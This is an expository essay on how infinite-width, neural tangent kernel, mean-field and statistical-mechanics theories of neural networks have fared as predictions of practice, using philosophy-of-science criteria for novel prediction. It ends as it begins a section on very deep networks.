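# How well infinite-width and statistical-mechanics theory has predicted deep learning practice, and what that means for AI alignment

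## What are infinite-width and statistical-mechanics theories of neural networks?

Infinite-width theory and statistical-mechanics theory are mathematical accounts of how artificial neural networks learn. Infinite-width theory describes what a network does as its layers grow wider without limit. Statistical-mechanics theory applies the methods physicists use for gases and magnets, which summarize the motion of countless particles with a few averages, such as temperature and pressure. A large network has billions of adjustable numbers, too many to track individually, but very large systems often behave more simply than medium-sized ones, and both theories rely on this.

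Critics complain that such theory trails practice, with engineers discovering what works by trial and error and theorists explaining it afterwards. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede that this is true today, but they expect the theory to succeed. Whether the complaint is fair matters especially to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, because they want to know how a system will behave before anyone builds it.

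### Networks and how they train

A neural network is a function f that turns an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for "cat". Between input and output stand layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers arriving from the layer before and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to the result; a common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer. A network with a single hidden layer (researchers usually say "two-layer", since it has two sets of weights) computes

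f(x) = s × [a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x)]

Here wᵢ lists the weights going into neuron i, aᵢ is the weight coming out of it, and s is a constant scale factor. Which infinite-width theory applies depends on how fast s shrinks as n grows.

Training begins with initialization: the computer draws every weight at random, usually from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero. The loss L then measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. A standard choice is half the sum of the squared errors. Writing θ for all the weights together, gradient descent repeats one small correction many times:

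θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L lists how much a slight change in each weight changes the loss, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time.

Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can observe every part of this recipe, including every weight and intermediate value at every step. The recipe is still hard to analyze because all these quantities affect one another nonlinearly. The infinite limits are a way to make these interactions average out.

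### Wide random networks are Gaussian processes

The oldest infinite-width result, from Radford Neal in 1994, describes the functions a one-hidden-layer network computes when its weights are random, before any training. With s = 1/√n and a fixed input x, each term aᵢφ(wᵢ·x) is an independent random number with mean zero. The size of a sum of n such terms is typically proportional to √n, so the factor 1/√n keeps the output at a steady size as the network widens. By the central limit theorem, the output's distribution approaches a bell curve as n grows, whatever the distribution of the individual terms, as long as their variance is finite.

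The same argument works for several inputs at once. The outputs at any finite set of inputs follow a joint bell curve, and that is the definition of a Gaussian process. Two things specify such a process completely, its mean (here zero) and its covariance, which records how strongly the outputs at two inputs x and x′ tend to agree:

Σ(x,x′) = the average of φ(w·x)φ(w·x′) over random draws of w

Mathematicians call a function like Σ, which scores the similarity of two inputs, a kernel. Once they have Σ, they can use it in place of the whole random network and compute exact Bayesian predictions by matrix algebra, without training.

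Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks by induction. If the values entering a layer already form a Gaussian process, each neuron in the next layer again adds up many independent terms, so its value is Gaussian too, and a fixed formula turns the kernel of one layer into the kernel of the next. Their main derivation sends the widths to infinity one layer at a time. In a real network every layer is finite at once, so the values entering the second layer are only approximately Gaussian, and the error could in principle build up with depth. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this problem with a proof in which all hidden layers grow together. The proof requires only that φ grow no faster than linearly, which is true of the ReLU and the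 other common choices. They also compared finite Bayesian networks with the matching Gaussian processes and found close agreement on five of six datasets.

At finite width, the kernel varies slightly between random draws of the weights. The 2025 text *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* gives a short calculation showing that the kernel's variance shrinks as 1/n, where n is the width. In the infinite-width limit, every draw therefore has the same kernel.

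### Training and the neural tangent kernel

A second kernel describes what happens once training starts. Take one gradient step on a single training example x′ with the correct answer y′, using the squared loss ½(f(x′) − y′)². The gradient of this loss is (f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′), where ∇f(x′) lists the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. The step therefore changes the weights by −η(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′). To find the effect on some other input x, multiply this change by the sensitivity of f(x) to each weight and add up:

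change in f(x) ≈ −η K(x,x′)(f(x′) − y′), where K(x,x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave K its name, usually shortened to NTK. The NTK measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For example, correcting the network on one photograph also shifts its answer on a second if their gradients point the same way, but not if the gradients are perpendicular. The NTK is also defined for any finite network at any point in training, where researchers call it the empirical NTK.

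In general K is awkward to use, because the gradients depend on the weights and the weights keep moving. The remedy is to linearize the network: replace it with the straight-line approximation to f around the initial weights θ₀,

f_lin(x;θ) = f(x;θ₀) + ∇f(x;θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

This model is linear in the weights, although it can be highly nonlinear in x. Its gradients with respect to the weights stay constant during training, so K does too, and we can solve the training dynamics analytically.

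1. Every gradient step adds some multiple of ∇f(xⱼ;θ₀) for each training input xⱼ. However long training lasts, the total change in the weights is a sum c₁∇f(x₁) + c₂∇f(x₂) + … over the training inputs.
2. The output at any input x has therefore changed by c₁K(x,x₁) + c₂K(x,x₂) + …, a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples.
3. Training on the squared loss ends when the outputs match the labels. That requirement fixes the coefficients: c = K⁻¹(Y − F₀), where K is now the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs, Y holds the labels and F₀ the initial outputs.
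4. If the network's output starts at zero, the final prediction is f(x) = K(x,X)K⁻¹Y, with X standing for the training inputs.

The last formula is kernel regression, a standard statistical method that predicts the answer for a new case as a weighted sum of the known answers. With very small steps, the training errors shrink as e^(−ηKt), so the part of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−ηλt). The network therefore fits patterns with large eigenvalues before those with small ones, which Jacot and colleagues offered as a theoretical reason for stopping training early.

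Jacot and colleagues proved that wide networks behave like their linearizations. For a two-layer network with s = 1/√n, K is an average over n neurons, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a fixed value as n grows. They showed that the NTK of a deep network likewise converges at initialization to a kernel that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, and that it stays constant during training. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that, for the squared loss and a learning rate below a certain threshold, the outputs of the real and linearized networks differ by at most order 1/√n throughout training.

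The NTK reduces to Neal's kernel Σ if training adjusts only the last layer of weights. Training the earlier layers adds further terms. Lee, Xiao and colleagues note that when gradient descent trains every layer, the Gaussian process it produces is generally not the result of any Bayesian calculation.

### How far does one weight move?

The NTK stays constant because individual weights hardly move. To see why in the two-layer network, suppose every aᵢ and wᵢ starts at order 1, meaning its initial size does not depend on n.

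With s = 1/√n, the derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ is φ(wᵢ·x)/√n, which is of order 1/√n. The NTK sums n products of two such derivatives, so it is of order n × (1/√n)² = 1, and a learning rate of order 1 changes the output at an ordinary pace. During training, each aᵢ then moves by about 1/√n, which in a network 10,000 neurons wide is about one hundredth of its starting size. The output still changes by a useful amount, because each of the n weights moves by about 1/√n and changes the output by about 1/√n times that, for a total of order n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. The same scaling holds for the incoming weights wᵢ, so each hidden neuron responds to a given photograph almost exactly as it did before training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues measured these changes in networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images of handwritten digits. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√n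 in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the layers between them.

If s = 1/n instead, each derivative is of order 1/n, and the NTK is of order n × (1/n)² = 1/n. With the old learning rate the output would barely change, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to n. Each weight then moves by order n × 1/n = 1, which is comparable to its starting size, however wide the network is. The total change in the output is still of order n × 1 × 1/n = 1. The drawback is that an untrained network of this kind has an output of only about 1/√n, so in the infinite limit it starts as the zero function.

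Researchers call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich. In the rich regime, the network's internal representation, the pattern of hidden-neuron responses to each input, changes to suit the data. This is usually called feature learning. Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to how a material responds to force. It springs back from a light force with its internal structure intact, while a heavy one deforms it permanently.

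### The mean-field limit

When every neuron moves, a fixed kernel no longer describes the network. In 2018 several groups found a replacement for two-layer networks with the 1/n scaling, among them Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*. They treat each neuron as a particle whose position is its list of weights θᵢ = (aᵢ, wᵢ). Because the output is an average over neurons, it depends only on how the particles are spread out, and the expected squared error becomes

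constant + (2/n) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ,θⱼ)

A physicist would read this as the energy of a gas whose particles are the neurons. V draws each neuron towards positions where its response correlates with the right answer, and U pushes apart neurons that duplicate one another. As n grows, the particles approach a smooth density, and gradient descent becomes a deterministic flow of that density, governed by a partial differential equation. This is called the mean-field limit, and theorists can study the flow without reference to n.

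Training can fail to reach the lowest error even though the error is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the density. Mei and colleagues explain that neurons move continuously and cannot jump from one region to another, so the density can get stuck in an arrangement that a jump would improve. However, they proved a general convergence result for a version of gradient descent with added noise. They also checked the equation against a simulation in which a network of 800 neurons learned to tell apart two clouds of points in 40 dimensions with the same centre but different spreads. The histogram of the network's weights followed the predicted curve as training went on. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, used the same particle picture to show that the error due to finite width falls as 1/n.

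The two scalings differ only by a multiplier on the output. Since 1/√n = √n × 1/n, the lazy network is a mean-field network whose output is multiplied by √n. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) includes such a multiplier, α, in its equation for the density, which connects the two limits. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018), which coined the word "lazy", showed that lazy training does not require great width. If the output of almost any smooth model is multiplied by a large α and starts at zero, the weights move only by order 1/α over any fixed stretch of training, because a tiny movement already produces the required change in output.

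Chizat and colleagues trained a small two-layer ReLU network to imitate another with three hidden neurons. In such a network, larger initial weights have the same effect as a larger output multiplier. When the initial weights were small, the neurons rotated until they lined up with the three target neurons, whereas with large initial weights they stayed close to where they began. The training loss fell almost to zero in both cases, but in a 100-dimensional version the error on new data rose with the initial scale. Simon and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional experiment with 200 neurons and an explicit output multiplier, α. The neurons grew and clustered around the target directions at α = 0.1 but hardly moved at α = 30. Chizat and colleagues also increased α in a standard image classifier, and its accuracy dropped and then levelled off.

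Deep networks also have a rich limit. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) give a quick derivation in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*. They start from a deep network with the lazy scaling and multiply its output by α, so each hidden response changes by about 1/(α√n) per step. Choosing α = 1/√n keeps that change at order 1 for every width n. This scaling underlies the maximal update parametrization, or μP, a set of rules for carrying learning rates from small models to large ones.

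### The statistical-mechanics tradition

Physicists had been taking large-system limits of neural networks since the 1980s, to answer different questions. John Hopfield's model of memory has N neurons, each either +1 or −1, and stores P patterns by strengthening the connection between any two neurons that agree across the patterns. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy and moves to states of lower energy until it reaches a local minimum, ideally the intact original. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli, 2013) reviews how physicists calculated the model's capacity. The physicists let N and P go to infinity with the ratio P/N fixed, and tracked the overlap between the network's state and a stored pattern, which is 1 for perfect recall and near 0 for none. For random patterns, recall works up to P/N = 0.138,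 or about 138 patterns per thousand neurons. Above that, the energy minima no longer resemble any of the patterns.

The overlap is an order parameter, a single number that summarizes the collective state of a huge system. The textbook example is the magnetization of a magnet.

In Hopfield's model the weights are fixed and the neurons fluctuate. In 1988, Elizabeth Gardner instead fixed the training examples, let the weights vary, and asked how much of the space of possible weights fits the examples. This makes learning a problem in statistical mechanics. The loss L acts as the energy, and each setting of the weights has probability proportional to e^(−L/T), where the temperature T sets the tolerance for error. It is hard to average the logarithm of Z, the sum of e^(−L/T) over all weight settings, across random draws of the data. The replica method instead averages Zʳ for whole numbers r, as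 if r copies of the network shared one dataset, and then lets r shrink to zero. This gives equations for a few order parameters.

To say anything about generalization, meaning performance on new data, the theory needs to know the right answers. Physicists supply them with a teacher-student model. One network, the teacher, has randomly chosen weights and labels the data; a second, the student, sees only the examples and tries to match them. The simplest case shows what order parameters are good for. Let the teacher compute w*·x/√d and the student w·x/√d, on inputs made of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The student's expected squared error on new data is |w − w*|²/d, which expands to

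Q − 2R + T*, where Q = w·w/d, R = w·w*/d and T* = w*·w*/d

The squared lengths of the two weight vectors and their overlap determine the student's performance, whether d is a hundred or a billion. *A statistical physics approach to learning curves for the Inverse Ising problem* (2017) uses the same three quantities as order parameters for a student that estimates the couplings in a network of interacting spins.

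Physicists usually let the number of examples and the number of weights in the student grow in proportion, and plot the error against their ratio. They do this because the behaviour is less interesting at the extremes. If the student grows while the number of examples stays fixed, the examples determine almost none of its weights, and the student can copy the teacher once the number of examples per weight grows without limit. The error can drop abruptly as the ratio changes. One well-studied drop occurs at the specialization transition, when hidden neurons that had all been doing roughly the same job begin to learn different features.

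### How the two theories fit together

Infinite width is also a large-system limit of the kind physicists study. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) compares the loss to energy, the weights to microscopic particles and the noise of stochastic gradient descent to an effective temperature. It compares having far more parameters than data to the thermodynamic limit, where random fluctuations vanish, and groups the Gaussian-process, NTK and mean-field results under that limit. The theories differ mainly in which quantities go to infinity and which stay fixed. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) classifies the literature this way, and the table follows its classification, with d for the dimension of the input.

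| Setting | Width | Training examples | Hidden weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow networks of classical statistical mechanics | Fixed as d grows | Proportional to d | Learn features, often through sharp transitions |
| Lazy or Gaussian-process limit | Far larger than the number of examples | Few relative to width | Stay essentially at their random starting values |
| Mean-field limit | Infinite, with output scaled by 1/n | Finite set or a stream of new examples | Move, so that the kernel adapts to the data |
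| Proportional width | Proportional to d | Proportional to d² | Can recover the teacher's weights |

The last row covers the newest theory, in which layer width is proportional to d. Such a layer has about d² weights, so the number of examples must also grow as d² to stay proportional to the number of weights. Barbier and colleagues solve this case for a student that has the same architecture as its teacher and makes the best possible (Bayesian) use of the data. They find that specialization begins in the layers nearest the input and spreads to deeper ones as the amount of data grows, and that practical training algorithms can get stuck in worse solutions, which the theory also predicts. Their theory describes only the trained network, whereas the NTK and mean-field equations follow training step by step.

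The two kinds of theory overlap. Atanasov and colleagues use statistical physics to calculate how the error of an infinitely wide lazy network falls as the amount of training data grows. For the rich limit, they use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered systems, which tracks the correlations between hidden responses to pairs of inputs during training. These correlations serve as order parameters for the infinitely wide network.

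## When does a theory's success count as a prediction rather than an explanation after the fact?

People who complain that theory trails practice assume that a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for explaining one that engineers already have. Philosophers of science have argued about this assumption since the nineteenth century. They say that a theorist who builds a theory to fit a known result accommodates that result, and they use "predictivism" for the view that predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodations do. Much of the argument is about what should count as a prediction.

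### Novel facts

In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) argued that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that we would have expected to fail if we did not have the theory. His example was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so that stars beside it should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expeditions photographed this shift in 1919. The prediction was risky because everybody before Einstein would have expected no shift, and finding none would have refuted the theory. The psychologist Alfred Adler took no such risk. When Popper told him about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child.

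A theorist can always rescue a refuted theory by adding an ad hoc hypothesis, an assumption made only for that purpose. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, therefore judged series of theories, in which each version repairs the one before. He called a series progressive if each new version also predicts some unexpected fact and experiments confirm some of these predictions, and degenerating otherwise. By this standard, replacing infinite-width theory's fixed kernel with one that adapts to the data is progressive only if the new theory also predicts something unexpected, beyond the discrepancy it was meant to repair, and experiments confirm some of these predictions.

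### Facts the theorist did not use

Under Popper's standard, Einstein gets no credit for explaining why Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, because astronomers had already known about the discrepancy for decades. That seems wrong. In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem that the theorist built the theory to solve. *On Novel Facts* (Carrier, 1988) quotes John Worrall's short version of the rule: "one can't use the same fact twice", once to construct a theory and again to support it. Philosophers call a fact that passes this test use-novel. According to Zahar, Mercury's orbit qualifies because Einstein did not use it to construct his theory.

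Worrall gives the example of a creationist who writes the known fossils into the creation story. The fossils are then a good reason to prefer that version of the story to others, but no reason to believe in creation.

Something similar happens whenever a theorist fits a constant. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, so a physicist has to calculate it from the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Worrall's view that these bands support the calculated wavelength only if we assume that light is a wave. If the physicist then uses that wavelength to correctly predict the pattern from a single slit, the new pattern supports the wave theory itself.

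Critics replied that how well evidence supports a theory should not depend on its author's biography. Two scientists might reach the same theory by different routes, and the same evidence would then support the theory when one proposed it but not when the other did. Carrier adds that historians often cannot establish how a theorist reached a theory. They have traced Lavoisier's oxygen theory to his interest in burning sulphur, vanishing diamonds, effervescence, the states of matter, acids, and the weight that metals gain when heated. Each account leaves a different set of facts to support the theory. Worrall's later work avoids this problem by asking whether a theorist needed a fact to construct the theory, regardless of whether the theorist used it. That question is also easier to answer in deep learning, because a published derivation shows which constants its author took from experiments,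 though not how many other derivations the author tried first.

### Overfitting and severe tests

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that building a theory to fit a fact weakens the support the fact gives it, because the theorist may have overfitted, matching the random noise in the data as well as the pattern. They compare two imaginary scientists. Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

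We can do without that evidence if we can inspect both theories. Hitchcock and Sober use the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable constants. Suppose a formula with two constants reaches a log-probability of −10 and a formula with ten constants reaches −5. The ten-constant formula fits better, but subtracting k gives it a score of −15, compared with −12 for the two-constant formula, so we should expect the simpler one to predict better. Once we know both scores, it no longer matters whether Penny or Annie saw the data beforehand. Counting constants works better for a theorist's formula than for neural networks, which can fit noisy training data exactly and still generalize. *What is overfitting* (2021) connects that puzzle to the philosophical debate.

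Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks a theory's success should be judged by how severe a test the theory has passed. A test is severe if the theory would probably have failed it had the theory been false. Novel predictions often meet this standard, but a claim built from the data can meet it too. In one of Mayo's examples, a teacher computes the average of a class's exam scores. The claim about the average is built from the scores, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were wrong.

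Another of her examples, a study of infant training, leads to the opposite conclusion. The study compared many early experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, so some strong correlations were likely to arise by chance. A researcher who picks one afterwards and proposes a theory to explain it has not tested the theory.

### Does timing matter in itself?

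Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) defends predictivism with a thought experiment about a coin. A spectator watches 99 tosses, recites the results and predicts that the 100th will be heads. A forecaster writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most of us would trust the forecaster far more about the last toss, although both predict heads. Someone guessing would get the first 99 right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, so the forecaster almost certainly has a reliable method.

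However, the date is only a sign of the reliable method. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". Someone who proposes a hypothesis in advance usually has independent reasons for it, and it is those reasons that make it credible. A mere guess is no more credible for having been made before the evidence came in. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), likewise argues that Maher's analysis reveals no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the historian Stephen Brush has argued that scientists gave no special weight to timing when they assessed the bending of starlight, Popper's favourite example.

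Accommodation may also have an advantage. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that scientists are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated data that a theory accommodates than data it predicts. This matters in deep learning, where an experimenter who has announced a prediction can adjust many settings until the expected curve appears.

Whether a theory came before the result it explains matters most when outsiders cannot see how many hypotheses the theorist tried, and matters little when the theory has no adjustable constants and anyone can check the derivation.

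### What machine learning researchers have tried

Psychologists use the term HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", for presenting an after-the-fact hypothesis as if it had come before the results. This is easy to do in deep learning, where a researcher can train many networks, notice a regularity, and write the paper as though a theory had suggested the experiment.

Preregistration guards against presenting an after-the-fact explanation as a prediction by having researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they run the experiment. Workshops at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2020 and 2021 tried it, with reviewers judging proposals before the researchers had results. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) still lists preregistration among the practices the field should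 adopt more widely.

Researchers have also tested many theories on the same networks. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) did this for 40 complexity measures, most of them from statistical learning theory or earlier experiments. A complexity measure is a number, computed without test data, that should be lower when the gap between a network's training and test performance is smaller. The researchers trained more than 10,000 image classifiers. The main experiment varied seven settings, including depth, width and batch size, with three values of each, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. The researchers trained every network to about the same low loss, because otherwise differences in loss would have shown which networks generalized better.

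Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by taking every pair of networks, giving +1 if the measure ranked the two correctly and −1 if it did not, and averaging the results. The score runs from −1 to 1. A measure can score well without capturing any cause of good generalization. They found that a measure that recorded only a network's depth, and otherwise guessed at random, would score 0.362. They added a controlled score that compares only networks differing in a single setting and then averages over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 there.

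Some respected theories did badly. A measure based on the largest singular values of the weight matrices had a controlled score of −0.434, so it tended to rank networks backwards. One of the highest scores, 0.516, came from a measure of how far the weights can shift, relative to their size, before training error rises.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averages still hide failures. They reasoned that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part, so they scored 24 measures by their worst case. They made over 1.6 million comparisons between networks that differed in one setting. Every measure got the direction of the effect wrong every time for at least one change of settings. Most measures handled changes in the amount of training data well, but many failed on most changes in depth. Width was hard to test because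 only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths showed an effect larger than the noise. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still reports only "varying levels of success" for such measures.

Dziugaite and colleagues also show why a correlation is not enough, using a linear classifier that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of w·x. One theoretical limit on its error is proportional to the length of w and may track the measured error closely from one dataset to the next. But doubling w after training doubles this limit and leaves the error unchanged, because every sign stays the same. The length of w is therefore a by-product of training and does not cause the error.

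### Do the explained phenomena matter?

A theory can pass a fair test and still explain something unimportant. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that many popular topics in deep learning research have little bearing on practice. They discuss double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and falls again as a network grows, and grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Their third example is the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains a small one that would train just as well alone. The original method for finding the small network required training the large one first, so it saved no computation. Still, 149 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2024 mentioned at least one of these three topics by name.

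One paper uses a spoof theory to show the problem with explanations made after the fact. It takes examples of double descent and grokking from the literature, rounds the networks' weights, and counts the prime numbers among them. In both cases the count tracked test performance, even though it made no use of the test labels. Because the theory was fitted to the curves it explains, nobody should expect it to work elsewhere, even if it could be called a unified theory. The paper argues that researchers should use strange phenomena to test broad theories, such as accounts of how error depends on model size, instead of devising a separate explanation for each phenomenon.

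The best objection to choosing research topics by their expected usefulness is that nobody can tell in advance which explanations will prove useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that a noisy estimate of usefulness is better than a random one, and that funding bodies rely on such estimates all the time. But their own survey weakens this reply, because they report that much of the practical value of this research came as a by-product. For example, work on grokking led researchers to discover a numerical instability in softmax, a function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and to develop a more stable replacement. Someone choosing topics by expected usefulness would have had little reason to foresee that. Rare phenomena can also be good evidence, as when Eddington used a solar eclipse to test Einstein's theory of general relativity.

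### Five tests and three grades

The arguments above suggest five questions to ask about any result that a theorist counts as a success.

1. Was the result known? The dates of the derivation and of the earliest observation usually settle this.
2. How many constants did the theorist fit? Choices between formulas count as well as numbers, if the theorist made them after seeing the data.
3. Does the result survive an intervention? An experimenter should change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the effect follows the theory.
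4. Do rival theories predict the same? The rivals include plain extrapolation from earlier measurements, which needs no theory at all.
5. Would engineers have found it anyway? This has no bearing on whether the theory is true, but it affects how much the theory contributed.

The answers about dates and constants decide the grade.

| Grade | Requirement | Example from physics |
|---|---|---|
| Advance prediction | The theorist derived the result before anyone had observed it | The bending of starlight |
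| Use-novel prediction | The result was known, but the theorist did not use it to build or tune the theory | Mercury's orbit, on Zahar's account |
| Postdiction | The theorist built or tuned the theory to fit the result | The two-slit bands that give the wavelength of sodium light |

An advance or use-novel prediction is strong if rival theories do not predict the same result and the prediction still holds when experimenters intervene on the system. Otherwise it is weak. A prediction that experiments contradict has failed, no matter how early it was made.

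Whether a theory predicted a result is a separate question from whether engineers did anything differently because of it. Engineers may leave a correct theory unused or find a false one useful. Ptolemy's astronomy made successful novel predictions even though it put the earth at the centre of the universe.

### An invented example

A batch is the set of examples used in one step of stochastic gradient descent. Larger batches make better use of parallel chips, but beyond some size they stop speeding up training. Suppose a theorist derives that the largest useful batch is B = c√n for a network of width n. Her theory does not determine c, so she measures B = 512 at width 256 and calculates c = 32.

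Engineers had already reported B = 1,024 at width 1,024, but nobody had measured a network of width 4,096. Her formula gives 1,024 and 2,048 for these widths, and a later experiment confirms the 2,048. The match at width 256 is a postdiction, since she used that measurement to set c. The match at width 1,024 is use-novel, provided she did not choose a square root over a cube root to fit that point. The match at width 4,096 is an advance prediction.

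But the engineers had given their wider networks more training data, so the extra data might explain the larger batches. The theorist repeats the measurements with the same data at every width, and the square-root rule still holds. She then changes only the amount of data, and B stays the same, as her theory implies.

A rival theory in which B grows in proportion to n² predicts a B of 131,072 for the widest network, so the experiment rules it out. But the advance prediction is still weak, because an engineer with no theory could also get 2,048 by drawing a straight line through the two earlier measurements on logarithmic axes. Suppose the theorist's equations also imply that doubling the depth halves B, while the rival theories imply no change. If a controlled experiment then finds that B halves, she has a strong advance prediction, because measurements at different widths could never have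 suggested this result.

Engineers would probably have found the value for width 4,096 within days by trying a few batch sizes. They might have taken longer to notice the effect of depth if they usually made networks deeper and wider at the same time. Even though the theory is right, it changes practice only if engineers start to use her formula instead of choosing batch sizes by trial and error. The formula would still have changed practice if someone later showed that it works for a different reason from the one she gave.

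## Did theory tell engineers how to train very deep networks?

The gradient reaches the early layers of a deep network by passing backwards through all the later ones. If each layer shrinks it a little, the early layers hardly learn, and if each layer enlarges it, training becomes unstable. Researchers had described these vanishing and exploding gradients by the early 1990s, and engineers had four good remedies by the end of 2015.

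- Xavier initialization (2010) sets the variance of the initial weights so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer.
- He initialization (2015) doubles that variance for ReLU networks, because a ReLU turns about half of its inputs into zeros.
- Batch normalization (2015) rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and variance throughout training.
- Residual networks, or ResNets (2015), have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output.

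In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (June 2016), Poole, Lahiri and colleagues worked out an infinite-width theory of the problem. Researchers now call the subject signal propagation.

### Order and chaos in random layers

Poole and colleagues considered an untrained network in which each weight has variance σ_w²/n and each bias, a constant added to a neuron's input, has variance σ_b². In a very wide layer, the inputs to the neurons follow a bell curve with some variance q, and the next layer's variance is

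σ_w² × (average of φ(√q z)²) + σ_b²

where z is a standard Gaussian number. If φ is tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, q usually settles at a fixed value q* within about four layers.

A similar formula tracks the correlation c between a layer's responses to two different inputs. When c reaches 1, the layer responds to both in the same way and the difference between them is lost. For two inputs that are already nearly alike, so that c = 1 − ε with ε small, the gap in the next layer is about χε, where

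χ = σ_w² × (average of φ′(√q* z)²)

and φ′ is the slope of φ. The behaviour of a deep network depends on whether χ is below or above 1.

- In the ordered phase (χ < 1), the gap shrinks at every layer, until all inputs look the same.
- In the chaotic phase (χ > 1), similar inputs drift apart, until their correlation says nothing about how similar they were at the start.
- On the critical line between the two phases (χ = 1), also called the edge of chaos, differences between inputs survive much longer.

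In simulated networks 1,000 neurons wide, the correlations followed the predicted curves.

The average squared gradient is also multiplied by χ at each layer. Over 100 layers, it falls to about 0.00003 of its original size if χ = 0.9 and grows nearly 14,000-fold if χ = 1.1.

### How deep can a signal travel?

After l layers in the ordered phase, the gap between two similar inputs has shrunk by a factor of χˡ. Since χˡ = e^(l ln χ), we can write this factor as e^(−l/ξ), with

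ξ = −1/ln χ

The depth scale ξ is the number of layers over which the gap shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7). In the chaotic phase, a similar formula gives the number of layers over which the correlation settles to its final value. On the critical line, ξ is infinite.

In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) reasoned that a network can learn only if information about its inputs reaches the last layer, so its depth should not be much greater than ξ. They trained fully connected networks of 10 to 300 layers, with many values of σ_w², on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Training succeeded up to a depth of about 6ξ. That limit is about 57 layers if χ = 0.9 (where ξ = −1/ln χ ≈ 9.5) and about 600 if χ = 0.99.

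The match was good, though Schoenholz and colleagues judged it by eye, drawing the curve 6ξ over a map of training accuracy. The curve followed the edge of the trainable region on both datasets, with two optimizers and for short and long training runs. They took the factor 6 from the experiments and could not explain it, so the theory did not predict it. However, a single fitted constant cannot produce the curve's shape, and the theory predicted in advance how the limit varies with σ_w².

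Dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, provided a more demanding test. Two copies of the same input lose different neurons and become less alike, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point. The theory therefore implies that even a tiny amount of dropout removes the critical line and makes ξ finite. In the experiments, switching off just 1% of neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. The depth limit was a strong advance prediction, because gradient sizes can remain stable under dropout, and a theory based on them alone would predict no limit. *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (2019) later gave a more precise formula for the limit.

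### Ten thousand layers

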